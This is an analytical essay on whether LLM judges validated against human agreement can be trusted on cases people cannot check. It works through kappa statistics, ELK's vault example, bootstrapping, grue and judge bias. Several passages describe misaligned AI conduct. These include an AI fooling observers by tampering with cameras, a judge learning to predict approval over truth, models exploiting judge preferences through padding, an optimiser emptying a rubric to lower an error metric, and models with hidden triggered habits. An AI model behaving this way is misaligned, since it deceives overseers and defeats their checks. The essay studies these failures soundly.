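# Can a Model Judge Validated on Human Agreement Be Trusted Where Humans Cannot Check?

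## Model judges, human agreement and cases people cannot check

A model judge is a language model that gives a verdict or score on the output of another system, usually another language model. Developers use model judges to compare systems on benchmarks, provide feedback for training new models, and label data. Models do this work faster and more cheaply than people.

The usual case for trusting a model judge rests on its agreement with people. Researchers have people and the judge grade the same outputs, then count how often the verdicts match. If the verdicts match often enough, they use the judge to grade outputs that no person has graded. Some of those outputs are ones people couldn't grade reliably, and for these the record of agreement may be the only evidence for the judge's verdicts.

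### What a judge takes in and gives out

According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a model judge receives the item to grade, the criteria, an instruction about format and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improving the item.

The simplest format is a single score, say from 1 to 10, for one answer. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can affect the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers. When they swapped the order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted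 a win only when the same answer won both times.

A rubric breaks the verdict into small items. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, asked models to find formulas that explain real scientific data. A judge that can run code then tested each formula against a fixed list of requirements from the scientific literature. The score is the share of requirements met, but a formula that contains a cheat, such as a hidden lookup table, gets zero however many it meets.

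### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the judge and a human rater give the same verdict. It has a well-known weakness: two raters who both say "right" most of the time will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. Suppose a judge and a person each mark the same 100 answers:

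| | Person: right | Person: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 85 answers, so Pₒ is 0.85. By chance, they would both say "right" in 0.90 × 0.85 of cases and both say "wrong" in 0.10 × 0.15, which makes Pₑ 0.78. Kappa is then 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. The judge catches only five of the fifteen answers that the person marked wrong. A judge that called every answer right would also reach 85% raw agreement, but its kappa would be zero.

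Zheng and colleagues made human agreement the standard test. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They defined agreement as the chance that one randomly chosen judge of each type would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Random voting would give 50% without ties and 33% with them. Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, gives roughly 0.70 between GPT-4 and humans and 0.62 between humans without ties, and 0.49 and 0.45 with them.

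The average also depends on how many easy pairs a test contains. Zheng and colleagues found agreement of about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was far better. They claimed only that GPT-4 could stand in for human preferences. On ten mathematics questions, each run with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials, including on some problems it could solve when asked directly. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written independently, the failures dropped to 3.

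The models in that study are long out of date, but researchers still use its test in a more elaborate form. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 model judges with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. In the first step, 36 judges met the required correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus. Han and colleagues then measured how many standard deviations each judge's kappa was from the human average. They labelled the 23 judges within one standard deviation "human-like" and the 4 judges more than one standard deviation above the average "super-consistent". They say super-consistency could mean greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the task.

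The bands have no fixed kappa cutoffs, because the average used for comparison changes with the judge being tested. GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, counts as human-like, while a smaller open model at 0.804 counts as super-consistent. A more important limit is that both judges and annotators were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it. The exercise therefore measures how well a judge can compare two texts when the correct answer is already known.

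Huang and colleagues applied the same standard in 2026. They compared each type of verdict with the majority label of five domain experts on 135 items, and obtained kappas of 0.82 for scientific validity, 0.84 for whether a formula recovered a hidden law, and 0.77 for whether a model had merely memorised a published formula. They accept the judges because each kappa falls within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. This comparison favours the judges a little, since the majority label of five experts is usually more stable than one expert's label. GPT-5.4-mini, the judge for validity and structure, also grades the work of GPT-6, which scores far above it on the benchmark's own tasks. A fixed rubric and the ability to run code presumably compensate for much of that gap, and the experts' labels support using this judge on items like the ones they labelled.

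In all of this work, a model judge passes if it disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with one another. High agreement can mislead even on cases that people can grade easily, because the judge and the raters may make the same mistakes. People may be unable to grade other cases at all.

### Five ways a case can be out of reach

A case is checkable when a stated group of people, with stated time and tools, can reliably tell whether the output is right, and uncheckable when they cannot. Whether a case is checkable therefore depends on the group, the time and the tools, which include access to records. METR, an independent evaluation group, had unusually deep access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,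 so outside readers cannot check conclusions that METR's staff could at least argue over with the documents open.

Often there are too many cases for people to read. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a six-step scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

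Anthropic's own models produced those ratings. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, a Claude-based agent catalogued about 15,000 tasks from the company's records. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the tasks were grouped into 542 categories at different levels of detail, that Claude investigated how the work was done, and that a separate Claude assigned the automation levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

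A person with access to the records could still rate any one of these tasks. If people re-rated a random sample, the judge's error rate on the sample would be a fair estimate of its error rate on the rest. A selected sample is much less useful. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the highest-priority ones to people. Those people can learn little from the 50 about what the system missed in the rest.

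Some cases need rare expertise to check. In the study by Huang and colleagues, one model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear-physics problem contained a resonance peak that does not exist. A reader who doesn't know the physics would see only that the formula fits the data well. Someone who knows how that nucleus behaves can reject the formula, but few people have this knowledge, and their time is limited.

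People cannot check a forecast until its outcome is known. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. The blogger thezvi then wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) less than a year away. In November 2026, no expert could say whether that forecast was right. A model judge could score its reasoning and people could agree with the score, but that shared assessment could still turn out to be wrong.

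A case can also be too hard for any person to check unaided, even with plenty of time. Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence. A grandmaster who sees one move from the middle of such a line cannot reliably tell whether it preserves the win, though anyone can check it in the tables the computers produced. A model judge that grades new research may face equally hard questions for which no such tables exist.

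Finally, there may be no settled right answer. One of Zheng and colleagues' questions calls for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and two careful readers can prefer different posts without either being wrong. The problem extends beyond taste. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well.

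These differences affect what a judge's validation can show. If there are too many cases to check, people can estimate how often the judge is right from a random sample. If checking needs a specialist, they can sometimes hire one. They can check most forecasts once the outcome is known, though that may be too late to be useful. If nobody can solve a problem, measuring the judge's accuracy requires a tool or indirect test in place of human judgement. Where no right answer exists, validation can only measure how well the judge reflects the spread of human opinion.

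### Evaluators in tiers

We can picture the arrangement as a stack of evaluators, each checked against the one above. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, the lowest evaluator is a numerical measure of how closely a formula fits data held back from the model. The model judge, with its rubric, is above that, and the five experts are above the judge. The lower evaluators are proxies, measures used in place of what one cares about. The reference tier is the evaluator whose verdict prevails in a disagreement and against which the others' errors are counted.

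Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it. In a stack of evaluators, the effect appears as a gap between a weaker evaluator and a stronger one. Suppose the weaker evaluator's score is w = s + e, where s is the stronger evaluator's score and e is the difference between them. Even if e averages zero over a random batch of outputs, choosing the output with the highest w favours a high e as well as a high s. If s and e are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, error accounts for half of the winner's expected advantage in w, so the expected improvement is twice as large on the weaker evaluator's score as on the stronger one's.

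Zheng and colleagues deliberately padded 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list and put the new version above the old one, which doubled the list without adding information. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer higher in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. A developer who trained a chatbot on GPT-3.5's verdicts could therefore have raised its scores by teaching it to pad, but using GPT-4 to check those verdicts would have exposed most of the padding.

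In an example from actual training in the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score from the GPT-4 judge rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. This evidence is suggestive, but MMLU tests only part of what makes an answer good, and the tuned model may well have become more useful to talk to.

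Huang and colleagues measured a gap of this sort more directly. They compared pairs of models on the same task and checked whether the one with the better numerical fit also had the more scientifically valid formula. With ties in validity counted as half, it did in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, barely better than chance, and in 66.4% when the difference in fit was large. They did not vary how hard the models optimised for fit, so the result shows that fit and validity diverge, but not whether more optimisation would widen the gap.

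In each of these examples, the researchers found the gap by comparing the first measure with a second. The padded lists show this most clearly, because the researchers had made the answers themselves and knew that the extra text was worthless. The evaluator at the top of the stack has no such check. It may have errors that a system can learn to exploit, and the formula still applies, with s now standing for the truth, but nobody can compute s. People are the top evaluator when they can check the cases. For cases too hard for anyone to check, some researchers use a panel of strong model judges instead, usually supported by the judges' agreement with people on easier cases, where people were the reference. What evidence could justify relying on an evaluator when nothing above it can reveal its mistakes?

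## The argument premise by premise: circularity, underdetermination or extrapolation

One answer is that agreement with people, however high, can never be that evidence. The argument for this compares two imaginary judges. A truth-tracking judge gives verdicts that follow whether the output is right, on checkable and uncheckable cases alike. An approval-predicting judge gives the verdict that human raters would give, including where the raters would be wrong. The argument has four premises:

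1. The evidence for a model judge is its agreement with people on checkable cases.
2. A truth-tracking judge and an approval-predicting judge would show the same agreement on those cases.
3. The two judges give different verdicts on some uncheckable cases.
4. Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not favour either.

The conclusion is that the validation gives no warrant for the judge's verdicts on uncheckable cases. Warrant means good reason to believe a verdict, and a verdict can be true without it. For example, a judge that chooses between two answers by flipping a coin is right about half the time, but the coin flip is not a good reason to believe any of its verdicts.

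*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) confirms that Premise 1 matches the usual practice. But Chehbouni and colleagues point out that advocates of model judges also appeal to how well the models perform on the tasks they grade. Where a model performs badly, say in mathematics, an advocate may add that comparing two answers is easier than producing one. Chehbouni and colleagues hold that weakness at a task can still make a model a worse judge of it. Whoever is right, the appeal to task performance doesn't come from the agreement score, and the argument as it stands leaves it out.

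### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give a clear model of the two judges. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. The AI's predictor uses the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video and would approve one that swapped the diamond for a fake or fed the camera a false picture.

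To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly about scenes they can't follow.

Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The "direct translator" finds where the predictor represents the diamond as being and puts that into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out the difference with two worlds that look identical on camera:

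| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

The reporter corresponds to the model judge, and the video to the output as a rater sees it. The analogy is inexact in one respect, because a developer who only prompts a model to act as judge has not trained it on the labels in the validation set. But developers usually train chat models on human ratings of other answers, so the judge could still have learned to predict approval. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or the other kind of reporter, and that this is enough to worry about.

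Premise 2 is exactly true only if all the labels are correct. If some are wrong, the test favours a judge that predicts approval over one that tracks the truth. Suppose people mislabel 10 of 500 cases. A judge that perfectly predicts their approval agrees with all 500 labels, while one that perfectly tracks the truth agrees with only 490.

Agreement scores can also hide cruder differences. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 and was off from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce this error, and at one point it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the software filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell to 0.92, so a constant score did slightly better on this measure than a model that had read the code.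 Using kappa would have revealed the problem, but no measure of agreement can distinguish two judges that give identical verdicts on every test case.

Premise 3 requires only that the two judges differ on some uncheckable cases. In many such cases, an ordinary rater's guess would happen to be right, and the judges would give the same verdict. The judges differ where raters would be wrong in a predictable way. In the vault, such cases may be common because the AI searches for whatever looks good on video, which includes some tampering.

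People's ratings can also be unrelated to what someone wants to know. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), human annotators scored models' reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 answers, their scores for comprehensiveness had almost no correlation with whether the model had correctly predicted the court's decision (r = 0.08). The annotators made no mistake, since comprehensiveness and correctness are different. But a judge that reproduced their comprehensiveness scores perfectly would be almost no help in telling which of the models' predictions were right.

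### The odds after 500 cases

Premise 4 follows from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | truth-tracking) / P(evidence | approval-predicting)

Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds, 1:1, and under each the judge has a 90% chance of agreeing with people on any checkable case. The judge then agrees on 450 cases out of 500. This result is equally probable under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1. Another 50,000 cases of the same kind would not change them either.

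A discriminating case has a known answer, and a truth-tracking judge and an approval-predicting judge would give different verdicts on it. Suppose the first gets such a case right 90% of the time and the second 10%. Each correct verdict then multiplies the odds that the judge being tested tracks the truth by 9. Starting from even odds, five correct verdicts raise them to 9⁵:1, or 59,049:1, which is a probability above 99.99%. With four correct verdicts and one wrong, the odds would be 9⁴ / 9, or 729:1.

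So a few well-chosen cases can distinguish between the two hypotheses when 500 others could not. But the figure of 59,049 depends on several assumptions. It treats the five cases as independent. If they are five versions of the same trick, they may be worth little more than one, which gives 9:1. It also assumes that the answers weren't in the judge's training data. And the calculation compares only two hypotheses, when a judge might also track the truth up to some level of difficulty and guess beyond it. Such a judge would pass if all five cases were below that level.

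### Someone had to know the answers

A sceptic can reply that somebody must have known the answers to those five cases, because they had planted an error, proved a result or waited for an outcome. Perhaps the judge predicts what that better-informed person would approve. We would expect 90% success on the five cases under this hypothesis too, so the results don't change its odds relative to the hypothesis that the judge tracks truth.

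Christiano and colleagues work through a series of such replies as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a bad reporter that would survive it. The builder first has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer now gets the case wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. This second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

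The builder then gives the operator AI assistants that speed up science and teach people the results. The breaker answers that training a network to make predictions may be a more efficient way to gain knowledge than helping people understand something. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The vault's AI could then contain knowledge that even the assisted operator lacks, and a reporter that imitates the assisted operator would pass every test while leaving that knowledge out.

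In a third round, the builder searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker points out that the picture that predicts best may not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber", and then people couldn't use it to label anything they care about.

The regress is real, but the sceptic concedes something at each step. The five cases nearly rule out a judge that copies ordinary raters, and wherever a better-informed person is right, a judge that reliably predicts her verdict is as useful as one that tracks the truth. How she learned the truth also matters. If she planted the error herself, the judge can predict her verdict only by finding the error. If she waited for the outcome of a forecast, the judge has to foresee the outcome. In both cases the judge has to find the truth to predict her approval, except where she too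 would be wrong, for instance because someone has falsified the record of the outcome.

Discriminating cases therefore extend the range over which we have evidence that a judge is reliable, but only as far as the best-informed available source can check. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, however capable the AI becomes. A much weaker guarantee is enough for someone who uses a model judge to grade physics problems slightly too hard for graduate students.

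### Why the argument is not about circularity

Critics often call the validation of model judges circular. The philosopher William Alston used the term "epistemic circularity" for an argument that defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that rest on the same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives his example of a track record for the senses. Someone lists many beliefs that came from the senses, notes that each was true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. But they could only check those beliefs by using their senses again. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable, but he also saw the problem that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same defence.

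Jonathan Vogel's fuel gauge example makes the fault easier to see. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's gauge works. Each day she reads it, believes the tank is as full as it shows, and notes that the gauge was right again. After many days she concludes that it has a perfect record. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, stipulates that the gauge is reliable but that Roxanne has no justification for believing either that it is or that it isn't. She would have ended up with the same perfect record if the gauge were broken, so the record is no evidence that it works.

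The obvious remedy is to require that a person know, on independent grounds, that a source is reliable before she can gain knowledge from it. Stewart Cohen argued that theories without some requirement of this kind make knowledge of reliability too easy. But the strict version leads to a sceptical problem known as the problem of the criterion. To establish that one source is reliable, a person needs a second source, whose reliability she must first establish with a third, and so on. (Sociologists of science describe a laboratory version, the experimenter's regress.) Every source would fail this requirement, including human raters, so a critic cannot use it to object to model judges in particular.

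Ordinary validation against human labels is not bootstrapping, because the labels come from people and a judge can fail the test, as 18 of the 54 judges did in the comparison by Han and colleagues. None of the four premises involves using a judge as evidence of its own reliability. Roxanne's record, by contrast, is equally probable whether the gauge is good, broken or painted on. Human labels eliminate many bad judges, but they don't distinguish between the two judges in premise 2.

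### Grue and the limits of a sample

The four premises describe underdetermination, in which the data fit two hypotheses that make different predictions about other cases. Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

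The approval-predicting judge resembles grue, with the limit of human ability in place of the date. Goodman argued that whether a definition contains a switch depends on the vocabulary, so the switch in grue's definition is not a reason to dismiss it. For someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (grue with the colours reversed), the definition of "green" needs a date. The same applies to judges. "Say what is right" is one rule that never changes, but so is "say what raters would say", and someone who thinks in terms of the second rule will see the truth-tracking judge as the one that changes when the cases get too hard for people.

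In a prize-winning entry to the Alignment Research Center's contest, Sam Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in a model's answers to catch a switch of this kind. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, taking one second to put a false screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator reports nine thefts and then none. The penalty would catch the simulator as long as situations that are similar in the world also have similar representations inside the predictor. The Alignment Research Center responds with the example of a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but describes a very different world. Measured against changes in the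 text, the translator's answers may be the ones that change abruptly. Goodman's point about vocabulary therefore also applies to a neural network's internal code.

The extrapolation objection is simpler and needs no clever rival hypothesis. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on 500 checkable cases drawn at random. Its error rate on checkable cases is then below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But if a quarter of the cases it will grade are uncheckable, its overall error rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 25%, because the sample included no uncheckable cases. The judge might follow the truth on easy cases and fail on the rest because they are too hard for it.

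The distinction matters because the complaints have different remedies. Labels from an independent source remove circularity. Researchers can address extrapolation by testing the judge on increasingly hard cases to see whether its accuracy holds up. Such testing does little about underdetermination as long as unaided raters supply the labels, because a judge that predicts approval will match those labels at every level of difficulty. The direct remedy for underdetermination is to test the judge on discriminating cases. The four-premise argument rests on underdetermination about a range of cases that the sample left out, and it would still hold even if every label came from people with no knowledge of language models.

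### When models help to write the answer key

Validation does become circular when model verdicts become part of the standard, as in the code-quality benchmark in which the rubric vanished. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the remaining 39. A judge that copied this model would match the reference on those 39 of the 54 directories, or 72%, whether or not the engineers would have agreed with it. The 0.3 figure gives limited reassurance about the 39, because it was measured on the directories used to tune the model. Wahi acknowledges that this is the arrangement criticized in the paper, and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

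*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) is a milder case of mixing human and model raters. Kutsyk and Zieliński studied models with hidden habits, such as answering in French when a trigger appears, and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether a model's description of itself named the habit. Six raters then checked the judge: four humans (the first author and three volunteers) and two models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). On a sample of 173 descriptions, the judge's headline kappa with the majority of all six raters was 0.53, and it was the same with the majority of the four humans alone.

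Pooling the human and AI raters made a difference in another sample, where the judge had already accepted every description as naming the habit. The humans rejected 36% of these descriptions as not naming it at all, and the AI raters rejected 14%. The pooled figure is 23%, which makes the judge look better than the humans' ratings alone do. The numbers are small, and the humans may have been wrong. On the 173 descriptions, the first author and the AI raters agreed with each other (kappa of 0.64 to 0.66) more than any of them agreed with the judge, while the volunteers' majority agreed with the judge at only 0.31. Kutsyk and Zieliński report the groups separately, so a reader can undo the pooling.

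Model raters deserve this caution because models tend to agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three model judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three humans on questions about culture. On a rubric for task quality, which is fairly easy to verify, agreement between models and humans was 88% as high as agreement among the humans. On two subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high. Adding models to the panel that sets the standard can therefore raise a model judge's score without making it more accurate, and the risk is greatest where the criteria are vague.

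### Is all model judging circular?

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) go much further, arguing that model judging is "circular by construction" and that neither a better model nor calibration can fix it. They criticize software in which a language model calls tools and treats whatever comes back as an observation. In one of their examples, the tool is a second language model, which returns a diagnosis of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The software accepts this as an observation and may then state the diagnosis as fact. They use the term "semantic laundering" for cases like this, where a claim gains standing because it has crossed an interface, although nobody has added an observation or a valid inference.

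Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem assumes that the system treats claims from models and tools as interchangeable, that it accepts any tool's result as an observation, and that claims written by models can influence which claims it may assert. If one model makes a claim and a second model, called as a tool, endorses it, the system treats the endorsement as an observation that helps settle the original claim's status. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that this justification is circular, because the same kind of process produced both the claim and the endorsement.

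That last step is weak. Two language models are the same process only in the sense that both generate text. By that standard, a second doctor's opinion would be circular support for the first doctor's. Alston's circularity requires that the case for trusting the second model rest on that model's own judgments. It doesn't rest on them if researchers have measured the model against human labels. By Romanchuk and Bondar's own definitions, an inference adds warrant when it brings in new observations, which human labels can provide.

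They also sort tools into observers (such as sensors), computations, and generators (such as language models), and they count a generator's output as weak evidence whatever its record. But people trust a sensor because someone has calibrated it, and a judge can have a calibration record too. Suppose a judge marks 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones as correct. If a new answer from the same range has even odds of being correct, a mark of "correct" raises those odds to 9:1. The calculation uses the judge's error rates, whatever kind of tool the judge is. It fails for uncheckable cases because the error rates there are unknown, which is the problem in premises 2 and 3 and does not involve circularity.

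Romanchuk and Bondar limit the theorem to software that doesn't distinguish between kinds of tools, and say that labelling tools by kind prevents the laundering. Within that limit, they are right that software shouldn't record a model's opinion as if it were a measurement. They are also right that swapping in a more capable judge adds no observations, so the old judge's record doesn't transfer to the new one, which needs its own test.

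### What "no warrant" would rule out

Taken literally, the conclusion of the four-premise argument rules out far more than trust in model judges. For any sample, someone can invent a hypothesis that fits it perfectly but is wrong about every other case. The results of a drug trial, for example, fit the hypothesis that the drug will stop working next January as well as they fit the hypothesis that it will keep working. If equal fit were enough to make a conclusion unjustified, nobody could learn anything from a sample about cases outside it.

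The error is in the step from premise 4 to the conclusion. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the data leave the odds between them unchanged. But how likely each one is also depends on the starting odds and on which other hypotheses the data have ruled out. Suppose that before any validation a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the judge tracks truth, a 10% chance that it predicts approval and an 80% chance that it is useless. High agreement over 500 cases all but eliminates the last possibility, and the other two rise to about 50% each. The validation has made truth-tracking five times as likely without favoring it over approval-predicting. A developer who had good reason to start with 19% for truth-tracking and 1% for approval-predicting would end at about 95% and 5% on the same data.

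The argument still supports a weaker conclusion. The agreement score rules out bad judges, but any reason to think a remaining judge tracks the truth rather than predicts human approval has to come from background knowledge.

People can ignore grue because nothing they know about emeralds would make their colour depend on a date. The approval-predicting judge is a more serious rival because we know how it could arise. Training on human ratings rewards a model for what raters like, including any wrong answers they prefer. A closer comparison than emeralds is a drug that has passed trials in adults and is about to be given to infants. Doctors know that infants process many drugs differently, so they ask for new evidence.

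Christiano and colleagues looked for background reasons in the structure of the reporter. A human simulator has to model how people reason, while a direct translator only has to look up the relevant facts, so a preference for simple reporters might select the translator. But translation becomes more complicated as the AI's picture of the world diverges from people's, and at some point simulation may be simpler. A preference for fast reporters has a similar weakness. Once a thief has fixed the camera so that nobody can ever notice a theft, a simulator can predict what people will believe without working out whether he will take the diamond, so simulation may be faster. The Alignment Research Center later received 197 proposals and published counterexamples to all the main families. These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not which reporter is more likely in practice.

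An agreement score of 85% can justify a good deal of trust in one judge's verdicts on cases humans can't check and almost none in another's, depending on the judge's abilities and its raters' mistakes. A model that reliably solves a type of problem has at least the ability to judge answers to it, but GPT-4's mistakes in grading mathematics show that a model may not use that ability. If raters' mistakes are random, a judge can't learn to predict them, so a judge that predicts their approval will mostly give the verdict they reach when they are right. If raters consistently overrate answers with confident prose or good-looking charts, a judge can learn to do the same.

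## What agreement with human raters measures

Even on cases that people can check, a judge gains agreement by sharing its raters' mistakes, and the gain can be large.

Suppose that each verdict is either "right" or "wrong", that the raters are correct with probability h and that the judge is correct with probability j. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are correct or both are mistaken:

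agreement = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)

The table shows four judges compared with raters who are correct on 85% of cases.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong on 5% of cases, independently of the raters | 95% | 81.5% |
| Wrong on 15% of cases, independently of the raters | 85% | 74.5% |
| Copies every verdict, including the errors | 85% | 100% |

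A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would pick the copy over the judge that is never wrong.

Agreement would rank the judges correctly if none of them shared errors with the raters. In this example, each extra point of accuracy would then add 0.7 of a point of agreement. But an agreement score doesn't reveal how many errors are shared. It gives the rate of disagreement, d, but not x, the share of all cases on which the judge is right and the raters are wrong. The judge's accuracy depends on both:

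j = h − d + 2x

A judge that agrees with these raters on 85% of cases could be anywhere from 70% to 100% accurate. One that agrees on 95% must be between 80% and 90% accurate. The upper limit is 90% because a judge that agrees this often must share at least two thirds of the raters' errors. Finding x requires a third source of evidence to establish who was right when the judge and raters disagreed.

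Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. If every question had a right answer and all errors were independent, the raters would be about 89% accurate and GPT-4 about 94%. If the raters were still 89% accurate but GPT-4 might share their errors, its accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 96%.

Taking a majority vote among raters removes some mistakes. If three raters are each 85% accurate and make independent errors, their majority is correct about 94% of the time. But if all three overrate confident prose, the majority will too.

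### How an accurate judge can rank models backwards

Even perfect labels don't make agreement a good guide to how well a judge compares models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give each output a true score s, which is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a proxy score s̃ from the judge. The model's quality, b, is its average true score. The judge bias is the average of s̃ − s, the amount by which the judge overrates the model. If the judge passes a share p of the right outputs and fails a share q of the wrong ones, then:

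agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Agreement here means agreement with the truth, so the raters' errors don't affect it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the judge passes 95% of the right answers and fails 60% of the wrong ones. The judge wrongly passes 8 answers and wrongly fails 4, so agreement is 88% and the model scores 84 instead of 80. This bias wouldn't affect a ranking if it were the same for every model, but it depends on how many answers the model gets right, and the judge's error rates can also differ from one model to another.

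Using a judge's answers as the key can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85, while Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a model matches the key only when it is also wrong. Model A does so on 15 of these and Model B on 5, so the judge scores A at 95 and B at 85. Dorner and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that this reversal happens whenever questions have two possible answers and the models are strictly better than the judge, meaning that they are right wherever the judge is right.

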